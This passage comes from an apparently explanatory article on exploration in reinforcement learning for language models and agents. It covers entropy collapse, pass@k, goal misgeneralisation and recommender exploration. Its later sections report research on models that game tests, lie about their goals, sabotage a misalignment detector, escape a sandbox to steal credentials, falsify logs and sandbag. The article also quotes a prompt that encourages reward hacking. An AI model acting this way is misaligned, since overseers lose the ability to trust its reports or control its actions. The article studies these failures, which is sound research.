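The covariance is positive when the actions the model favours have the higher advantages. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the favoured token works better and an update raises its probability to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the rare token works better and the update raises its probability to 15%, entropy rises to 0.42. The actions a trained language model favours are usually good, so the covariance stayed positive throughout Cui and colleagues' test run. It was smaller on hard problems, where the model's confidence predicted success less reliably.

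*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which a model with lower entropy finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of answers. Sampling at a higher temperature only postpones the collapse in entropy, according to work reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that models with more severe collapse are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

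Cui and colleagues' remedy targets the few tokens that cause most of the loss of entropy. At the first training step of a 7B model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. One version, Clip-Cov, leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. After entropy had collapsed under ordinary GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model.

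These gains are better evidence that exploration matters than the fitted curve is, because entropy and scores would both change during training even if neither affected the other. But higher entropy alone was not enough to improve scores. A standard entropy bonus had little effect at small weights and made entropy explode at large ones. One weight in between kept entropy steady, but scores were no better than in the other runs. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point also kept entropy steady but lowered scores.

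*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several of these methods on 3B and 7B models and finds that their scores do not follow their entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training and still solved 71% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, with the 7B model. The best method solved 77%. So the formula may accurately describe one way of training a model without setting a limit for other ways. Cui and colleagues say that it may not be universal, since researchers using other models or off-policy data have seen different patterns.

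In the same comparison, a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they reached the length limit, and it almost stopped putting its final answer in the required box. By then, nearly every group contained only failures, so most updates had no difference in rewards to learn from. Clip-Cov could not help because it acts on tokens with high covariance, and most updates had no such tokens.

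### New abilities or better odds

The usual score, pass@1, measures how often a model is right on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The two measures can rank the same models differently. In the table's hypothetical example, a base model occasionally solves each of two problems, while its trained version reliably solves one but no longer solves the other.

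| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from 7B to 32B with versions trained with RLVR on maths problems, and made similar comparisons for coding and image questions. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them, usually somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

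Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not taught them new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers to two of these problems. A 7B model that had instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every k (the number of attempts allowed per problem).

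Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its performance slightly, but it still fell behind the base model at large k. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little, but not enough to change this result.

The simplest objection is that a model can guess the answer to a maths problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved in one set of school maths questions, at least one answer had sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five out of six problems, leaving out an unclear case. Guessing is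 also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, since a program would rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

Pass@k at large k can show that a model already produces a correct solution within k attempts, or that training has made some solutions so rare that they no longer appear within k attempts. It cannot show that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times in a row might still succeed on about 1% of attempts, and any model that gives every token some probability will eventually write every possible answer. Yue and colleagues make the same point about random text, and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic.

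A high pass@1,024 does not make the base model as useful as the trained one. Someone who wants a proof has to pick the right answer out of a thousand, which is easy with a proof checker and hard without one. Raising the chance of success on a single attempt from one in a thousand to one in two could reasonably count as a new ability, even if pass@k at a large enough k were the same before and after training.

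ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. The team trained a 1.5B model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. On many tasks, the starting model failed no matter how many answers they sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time. In group-based training, a model can't learn from a task on which every attempt gets no reward, so it must have found rare successes during the long training run, received partial credit, or carried over skills from other tasks. Any of these would go beyond what Yue and colleagues saw. Their main experiments may have been too short, or their problems too familiar, to show it.

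Both results are compatible with the theorem on base-model coverage, which makes rare solutions expensive to find but doesn't put them out of reach.

### Exploring strategies instead of tokens

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), Szot, Kirchhof and two colleagues at Apple tried to exceed the base model's limits by changing how the model searches. They trained models as agents that write code, use phone apps, call software tools or move objects around a simulated house. The agent received a reward only if it finished the task.

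SGE has the model write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the output at a lower one, so the strategies vary but the model still carries them out carefully. During training, SGE sometimes shows the model a strategy that failed on the same task, along with any error messages, and has it criticise that strategy and propose a different one. At other times it shows the model a strategy that worked.

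In one phone task, the agent had to save a note with the extension .txt instead of .md. A 3B model kept tapping the filename, and ordinary sampling only varied where in the filename box it tapped. With SGE, its taps spread over several parts of the screen, including the menu that changes the extension.

In the coding task, the 4B base model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts no longer solved more. SGE reached a pass@1 of 73%, compared with 64% for the best of the other training methods, so it solved more of these problems in a single attempt than the base model did in 2,048. Its pass@1 also exceeded the base model's ceiling in the simulated house. In the other two environments, its pass@1 stayed below the ceiling, but it solved more tasks than the base model when both had many attempts.

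The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set. The table shows average pass@1 over three training runs.

| Task | Model size | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4B | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 3B | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Simulated house | 4B | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Software tools | 8B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The GRPO runs also had the model write a strategy first, so the difference came from varying the strategies and learning from earlier ones. Reflecting on failures helped more than reflecting on successes. The learner could use each failure to decide where to look next, like the agent with a memory that opened the combination lock in 21 attempts. The base model made its 2,048 attempts independently, without learning from earlier failures. Its 69% is therefore an upper limit for repeated attempts without feedback, and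 the base model might have done better if it had seen the same error messages.

SGE also relies on the model generating sensible ideas to try. On a set of especially hard coding problems, SGE clearly helped 4B and 8B models but barely helped a 0.6B model, which solved almost nothing with or without it.

### Other ways to widen the search

Some methods give the model a hint during training to make success more likely, so fewer groups of attempts consist only of failures. Szot and colleagues describe a method that derives its hints from the correct answer, so it can't be used for tasks that have no recorded answer.

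A more common approach adds each token's entropy to its advantage, which rewards the model for being uncertain. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty means different things in right and wrong answers. The researchers cut off a 4B model's finished answers at points where it had been confident or uncertain, and had it continue 64 times from each point. If the original answer was right, the model succeeded again 58% of the time from confident points and 39% from uncertain ones. If the original was wrong, it recovered 7% of the time from confident points and 16% from uncertain ones.

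EAPO gives extra credit to uncertain choices in right answers and a larger penalty to confident choices in wrong ones. Trained this way, the 4B base model averaged 31.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 24.5% for GRPO and 25.4% for the plain entropy term. A 4B model that had already learned to reason at length gained much less (72.4% against 70.4%).

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, address groups in which every answer is wrong. For these problems, their method, UEC-RL, samples a larger group at a higher temperature and keeps only the answers that score above that group's average. It later trains the model on these successes again so that it doesn't lose them. Easy problems keep their normal temperature, so the extra randomness doesn't spoil answers the model can already give. If every answer in the larger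 group is also wrong, the model still learns nothing from the problem.

Poly-EPO, from Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, rewards sets of answers for being both right and different from one another. Another language model sorts the answers by the approach they take, and each set of n answers gets a score of

(average reward) × (number of different approaches / n)

Poly-EPO scores a set of answers by multiplying their average reward by the number of distinct approaches divided by the number of answers. Four right answers that share one approach score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while two right and two wrong answers that use three approaches between them score 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. An answer's advantage depends on how well the sets containing it score, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage by using a new approach. With a separate bonus for variety, the designer has to choose its weight,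 and wrong answers become less likely to get a positive advantage as the model improves. Multiplying avoids both problems. But if every answer in a group is wrong, every set scores 0, so Poly-EPO cannot learn from that group either.

Poly-EPO improved a 4B model's pass@k by up to 20% on maths problems outside the training set. The same model trained with GRPO fell behind its base model by k = 32, as did a version with a separate variety bonus. During training, the number of different successful approaches rose steadily with Poly-EPO but began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO.

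Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty using the model's own internal activity. They average the activity of its last layer over an answer to get a list of numbers h, and the novelty of a new answer is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ combines the lists from the other answers with a small constant. In the simplest case, with lists of length 1 and a constant of 1, an answer that points in the same direction as nine earlier ones has a novelty of 1/10, and one in a completely new direction has a novelty of 1. This is close to the count-based bonuses for video games, with similar answers taking the place of repeated visits. It also needs no extra network to train, unlike random network distillation.

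With this bonus added to the reward, a 7B model solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as one trained with GRPO did in 256. The bonus also removed the loss at large k that Yue and colleagues had found. It differs between answers even when they are all wrong, so training can update the model from a group of failures. However, that update favours unusual answers without distinguishing those that are closer to being right.

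The table lists the main results. They come from different models, training data and tests, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it encourages | Model size | Result | GRPO or best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term | Uncertain tokens | 4B | 25.4% on maths | 24.5% |
| EAPO | Uncertain choices that succeed | 4B | 31.0% on maths | 24.5% |
| KL-Cov | Slower changes to a few tokens | 32B | 52.2% on maths | 45.8% |
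| UEC-RL | Hotter sampling after total failure | 7B | 53.6% on mixed tests | 50.3% |
| Poly-EPO | Sets of right and varied answers | 4B | pass@k up to 20% higher | Below base model at k = 32 |
| Representation-based bonus | Unfamiliar internal activity | 7B | 80 attempts | 256 attempts for the same score |
| SGE | Different strategies | 4B | 73% of coding problems | 64% |

Direct comparisons suggest that results depend on what the model varies. Szot and colleagues tested an entropy term and a version of random network distillation on the coding problems. Both made the model's tokens more varied, but neither exceeded the base model's ceiling, since many different tokens can produce programs that do the same thing. The ranking among methods that work on tokens is less stable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an entropy term did slightly better than KL-Cov on a 7B Qwen model and slightly worse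 on an 8B Llama model.

It is hard to know how these methods behave in the largest models. KL-Cov's gain was three times as large at 32B as at 7B, and SGE needed a reasonably capable model, which suggests that exploration could help more at larger scales. But EAPO's smaller gain on a model that already reasoned well suggests the opposite. Frontier laboratories have published few comparable measurements of exploration in their own training. DeepSeek is a partial exception. Yue and colleagues note that in 2024 it reported a pattern similar to theirs for one of its maths models, on two benchmarks.

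### Why random rewards can help

In 2025, researchers found that Qwen maths models improved markedly on MATH500 when a coin flip decided each reward, although random rewards should achieve nothing if training works by reinforcing successful exploration. Other researchers improved models by training them only to be more confident. Neither method used information about which answers were right, and the second deliberately reduced exploration.

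Some researchers suspected that random rewards helped because the test problems were already in the Qwen models' training data, so any further training might bring back memorised answers. Others suggested that the cause was clipping, which allows common tokens to gain more probability than rare ones. This might strengthen whatever the model already tended to write, which is often right in a good model. A third group doubted that there was much to explain, since random rewards did not reliably help in their own experiments.

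Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, presented at ICLR 2026. They trained a 7B Qwen maths model many times with coin-flip rewards, both with and without clipping. Entropy fell steadily with clipping, and scores sometimes fell too, whereas entropy rose and scores often improved when clipping was turned off. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the researchers calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed. Clipping therefore reduces exploration in this setting, but it cannot have caused the improvement in scores.

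Turning off clipping has its own risks. Without it, an 8B Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its updates became so large that its performance collapsed.

Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of lower entropy depends on how likely the model already is to answer correctly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time. Halving its temperature raises the probability of the right answer to 69%. If that probability starts at 40%, the same change lowers it to 31%. In their experiments with rewards assigned by coin flip, the 7B Qwen model made no steady progress on hard competition problems, while the 8B Llama model and a 32B model improved.

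They also calculate how much harm random labels do. If n of the G answers in a group are right, coin-flip rewards reduce the learning signal in favour of the right answers by an average of

n(G − n) / G

For a group of 16, that amount is 4 when half the answers are right and 0.9 when 15 are. When nearly all the answers are right, the amount also varies less from group to group, and less of it comes from rewarding wrong answers. This fits the observation that strong models had smoother training runs and were more likely to improve.

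The calculation is a better explanation of why strong models suffer little harm than of why they improve. The average reduction exactly equals the signal that correct labels would have given, so coin flips favour right answers no more than wrong ones on average. Falling entropy could explain gains in models that are usually right, but scores also rose in runs where entropy increased. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither higher nor lower entropy reliably improves performance.

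Their evidence against memorisation is also incomplete. A 1.5B Qwen maths model that may have seen the test problems did not improve as the larger one did, so having seen them is not enough to produce the improvement. But the 8B Llama model that did improve came from models that also showed signs of having seen MATH500.

The main results for most of the exploration methods in the table come from Qwen models on maths benchmarks, where scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. Comparing a method with GRPO on the same model removes some of this uncertainty. Repeating the run with random rewards would remove more, because it would show how much of the gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

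## Experiments on which goals an agent ends up with

An agent can earn every reward in training and still learn to pursue something its designers didn't intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

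When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct.

A test score can fail to reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because the agent can pick up coins in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

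Langosco and colleagues also let agents walk through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right and the part that estimates reward had learned to favor being at the wall, but neither had learned to get the coin.

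### What the environment offered and what the agent tried

More exploration could hardly have corrected this, because the gap in coverage came from the original levels. Every route to the coin was also a route to the end, so even an agent that tried all of them would have collected data that fitted both goals.

Changing the training levels helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept heading for that corner when the cheese moved, and agents relied on location until the area where cheese could appear in training was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization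 via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by the agent's regret protects against goal misgeneralization better than varying levels at random, though not in every case.

All these experiments varied the environment but not the method of exploration. Yet even when the levels contain the missing information, exploration must affect whether the agent learns from it. Suppose a coin sits on a ledge above the agent's usual path. If the agent always runs underneath, it never gets a reward for climbing to the coin, so moving the coin there teaches it nothing about going after coins. If it climbs up once in 100 attempts, training can reinforce the climb. The agents in the 2% experiment must have reached enough of the moved coins to learn from them, but the experiment doesn't show how much exploration that took.

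*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the opposite comparison, in which agents train on the same level but explore it differently. In its example, based on a game about fish, two agents learn the same best route. One has also run into the big fish from every direction, so it is closer to having learned "avoid the big fish" and should cope better when a new level puts the fish somewhere else. The example illustrates how exploration could matter, but it concerns skill more than the choice of goal.

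Exploration and the training levels don't fully explain what an agent learns to pursue. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the agent probably preferred yellow because colour was easier for the network to learn.

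### Goals that an agent learns early

In the debate over Turner's argument, Steven Byrnes claimed that what an agent comes to want early in training can shape what it learns later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then produced 96 more agents by training copies of each one on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

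In the tests, the researchers placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Training did not require agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. In about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

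Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent that moved from red crosses to black crosses would have less reason to learn about black. Reversing the order of the two stages could substantially change the final preferences.

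Exploration could contribute to this. An agent that already heads for crosses will soon find a black cross and have little reason to try anything else. But Brown and Young did not vary exploration, and their results have a simpler explanation. Once one feature predicts the reward well, little error is left for the network to learn about another. Their agents also favoured shape over colour, unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will favour in a new setting. The experiment supports Byrnes's claim that order matters, but these agents were far too simple to have thoughts about reward.

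### Learning to cheat, and what came with it

The tests that grade language models' code during training sometimes accept programs that don't work, and models can find these flaws in the reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to exploit such flaws.

MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model about the hacks, so it did not have to discover them unaided. They either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents about them, such as invented news articles and research papers (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). A typical hack ends the program with a code that means "success" before any test can fail.

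The model began to use the hacks during reinforcement learning on real programming environments, where they earned reward. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then wrote a reassuring lie. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do these things. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming work.

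Strict warnings against hacking in the prompt led to far more misalignment, while prompts that allowed or encouraged hacking led to much less. One such prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and an explanation that this will help researchers find weaknesses in the environments. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to connect cheating with deceit or sabotage. *Shallow Beliefs* finds that training on synthetic documents does not give the same protection.

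The environments had the same loopholes whichever prompt the model saw. So training can reinforce a hack once the model discovers it, but the discovery doesn't determine what the model learns from the experience. The prompt may also have tied the misbehaviour to one context, and a model that cheated only with permission could look safe in tests that never give it permission.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study with two sizes of two open models, Olmo and GPT-OSS. They scored each trained model on six tests of misalignment and averaged the results. The table shows the highest average among the runs they list for each of the three models with figures.

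| Model | Hacks described in the prompt | Hacks described in documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.3% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | Did not learn to hack | 2.3% |

The Olmo averages come largely from one test, which checks whether the model would frame a colleague. The 7B model that scored 12.8% framed the colleague in 65% of cases, which accounts for nearly 11 of its 12.8 points. GPT-OSS 20B rarely or never framed the colleague, and its averages came mainly from a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. With both kinds of description, the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, became less misaligned after it learned to hack. Learning to cheat on tests can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but not reliably.

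Training on the documents may itself explain some of the harm. In the replication, two of the four models became more misaligned after this training, before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. To isolate the effect of the hacks, Golechha and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning in environments where the hacks didn't work. Olmo 32B trained on the documents became significantly more misaligned when the hacks worked than when they didn't. For Olmo 7B, the difference was less clear because the comparison model had also become more misaligned.

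### Discovery sets the rest in motion

In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, both GPT-OSS models knew about the hacks from the documents but did not learn to use them. They did learn to use the hacks when the prompt described them, even though it also told the models not to cheat. Knowing about a hack seems to affect training only if it makes the model likely enough to try the hack, after which reward can make it common.

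*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) changed that starting chance more directly. Its models had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, but they could also cheat by editing the file that stated the problem or the file that tested the answer. When the researchers trained eight models this way, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle.

In the next experiment, the researchers trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions (fewer than 200) were hacks, included because the test had accepted them. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but many learned to cheat within 100 steps. One 7B model that had not cheated before ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Other models did not learn to cheat, including an 8B Llama model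 that hardly ever did so.

A further test kept the number of examples at 2,000 and changed only the proportion of hacks. All three models began cheating later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Dataset size can't explain this difference, which is consistent with the examples making the models more likely to discover hacks early. But the examples may also have taught the models that cheating was acceptable, and the experiment can't separate this from their effect on what the models tried.

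The examples seem to have affected the kind of cheating too. The 7B model almost always disabled the test, much as the stronger model had sometimes done in its solutions. A 3B model that found its own hack always changed the target number to one it could reach. The two models also differed in size, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a 4B Qwen model learned without hints to overwrite the function that tested its code. It began doing so after about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed.

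Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, came closest to varying exploration itself. They trained models in 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's rollouts were hacks. They varied the model's size, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem (16 to 64).

Hacking began after fewer training steps when Deng and colleagues used more rollouts per problem. A group of 64 rollouts is nearly four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain a rare hack, so discovery could explain the result. However, a step with 64 rollouts per problem also uses four times as many answers as a step with 16, so hacking might start sooner simply because each step contains more training.

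A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the halfway point sooner. That fits the earlier growth model, in which a strategy's starting share mattered much less than its advantage in reward. Runs with identical settings also reached the halfway point at different times, so chance matters too. Starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues simulated different problem orders in advance and found some that let training on the same problems run 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

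### When the grader becomes the goal

A model may learn a few reward hacks without coming to pursue reward in general. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a large Anthropic model that does seem to pursue reward in general. They trained it on 80 production environments they knew could be hacked. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

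Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a misaligned way to score highly. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, sabotaged the researchers' code and lied about hostile goals. The starting version of Qi and colleagues' model never carried out an unauthorised attack, so something in the training caused the change. But Qi and colleagues did not vary exploration, and comparing the trained model with the starting version can't show how much of the change came from the hacks and how much from further training of any kind.

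To find out whether a model pursues reward, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what models believed. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length. The versions were saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

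They trained one copy of each version on synthetic documents in which the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was

rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when users prefer it

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the difference of 30 percentage points would show that the model sided with the grader. Reversing both preferences at once matters because a model that learns only that graders like a style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers repeated the test with three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They also tested conflicts between the grader's preference and things other than the user's preference, including the wishes of OpenAI's leadership and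 an invented European law.

Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was large and steady on some tests but small or uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then used documents about honesty. Some copies of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

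| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

However, the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

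Later versions might just have absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked both possibilities and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend. The changes were also smaller in conflicts without the grader, which counts against a general improvement in following documents. However, all the evidence for a trend comes from a single training run.

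Exploration didn't vary in this study either. The late version had more training, and so more chances to find that paying attention to the grader brought reward. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack tests give some support to this account. On one style choice, the difference in favour of the grader, averaged over its three opponents, rose from 33 to 86 points for a GPT-OSS model and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the hacks these models had learned, so the change seems to go beyond a habit of editing test files.

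The method can also miss reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean the set-up was poor. The negative result for Olmo 3 mentioned earlier may therefore mean either that the model didn't become a reward-seeker or that the test couldn't detect it.

### Reasoning about being graded

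*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, examines the model's written reasoning from the same o3 training run. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how often the model thought about how someone might grade or monitor it. They call this metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

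In tests of alignment, the share of attempts in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. It never said so in tests of ability, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight (metagaming) increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

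The increase depended on what the model had to gain. In one experiment, the model talked more often about being tested as training went on if the researchers had told it that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, but not if they had said that a low score would.

Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of the run, which complicates the idea that a model must first discover a hack. Thoughts about the grader may also help a model earn reward honestly, for instance by leading it to check what a hidden test might require. If so, training could reinforce these thoughts without any successful hacks. Turner allowed for something similar in a later correction, since a model that has read about reward may think about it from the start.

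Højmark and colleagues cite a more direct test by Anthropic on another model, Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model used the representation to earn reward, although suppressing it might also have disrupted other abilities.

More metagaming didn't always mean worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. Later training, which included safety training, also had mixed effects:

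| Test | Metagaming before and after later training | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first row could mean that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Some of the earlier rise could also have come from the model writing down more of the thoughts it already had.

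The evidence comes from observing one training run without changing how the model explored, so exploration's role is still an inference. A separate 2026 study found that models can influence what they learn by changing how they explore.

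## Exploration in live systems and what incident reports show

Companies also run exploration on the public, most often through recommender systems, which choose the video, song or product to show someone next. This is a bandit problem with billions of options. The system learns only from people's reactions to what it shows them, so a good video that nobody has seen can stay at the bottom of the ranking indefinitely.

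In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind measured the value of breaking this loop. They ran their experiments on one of the largest short-form video platforms, which has billions of users.

### Splitting the videos as well as the users

An ordinary A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares how they behave. This comparison is misleading for exploration because unproven videos often lower engagement at first, and the benefit takes a long time to appear. The system also starts recommending good videos to the other group once users in the exploring group have discovered them, so the measured difference between the groups includes the early drop in engagement but leaves out much of the later gain.

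Su and colleagues therefore split the videos too. For example, an experiment arm with 5% of users would show them only the 5% of videos assigned to that arm. The two shares had to match because 5% of users exploring the entire collection would spread their views too thinly to change anything. The researchers also often kept all of a creator's videos in the same arm.

The control arm used the platform's normal system, which had no explicit exploration. The other arm reserved some slots for videos that were new or had attracted little interest so far, choosing ones similar to what the user had already watched. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots. The researchers counted only what happened to the video after that, so the extra exposure could not directly inflate the result.

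| Positive interactions after leaving the reserved slots | Period | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase stayed near 50% even among the biggest hits, so the reserved slots did more than give weak videos a brief lift. The gap in early successes also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group made more videos that caught on. A standard bandit model leaves out this effect because it assumes that the agent's choices don't change the options.

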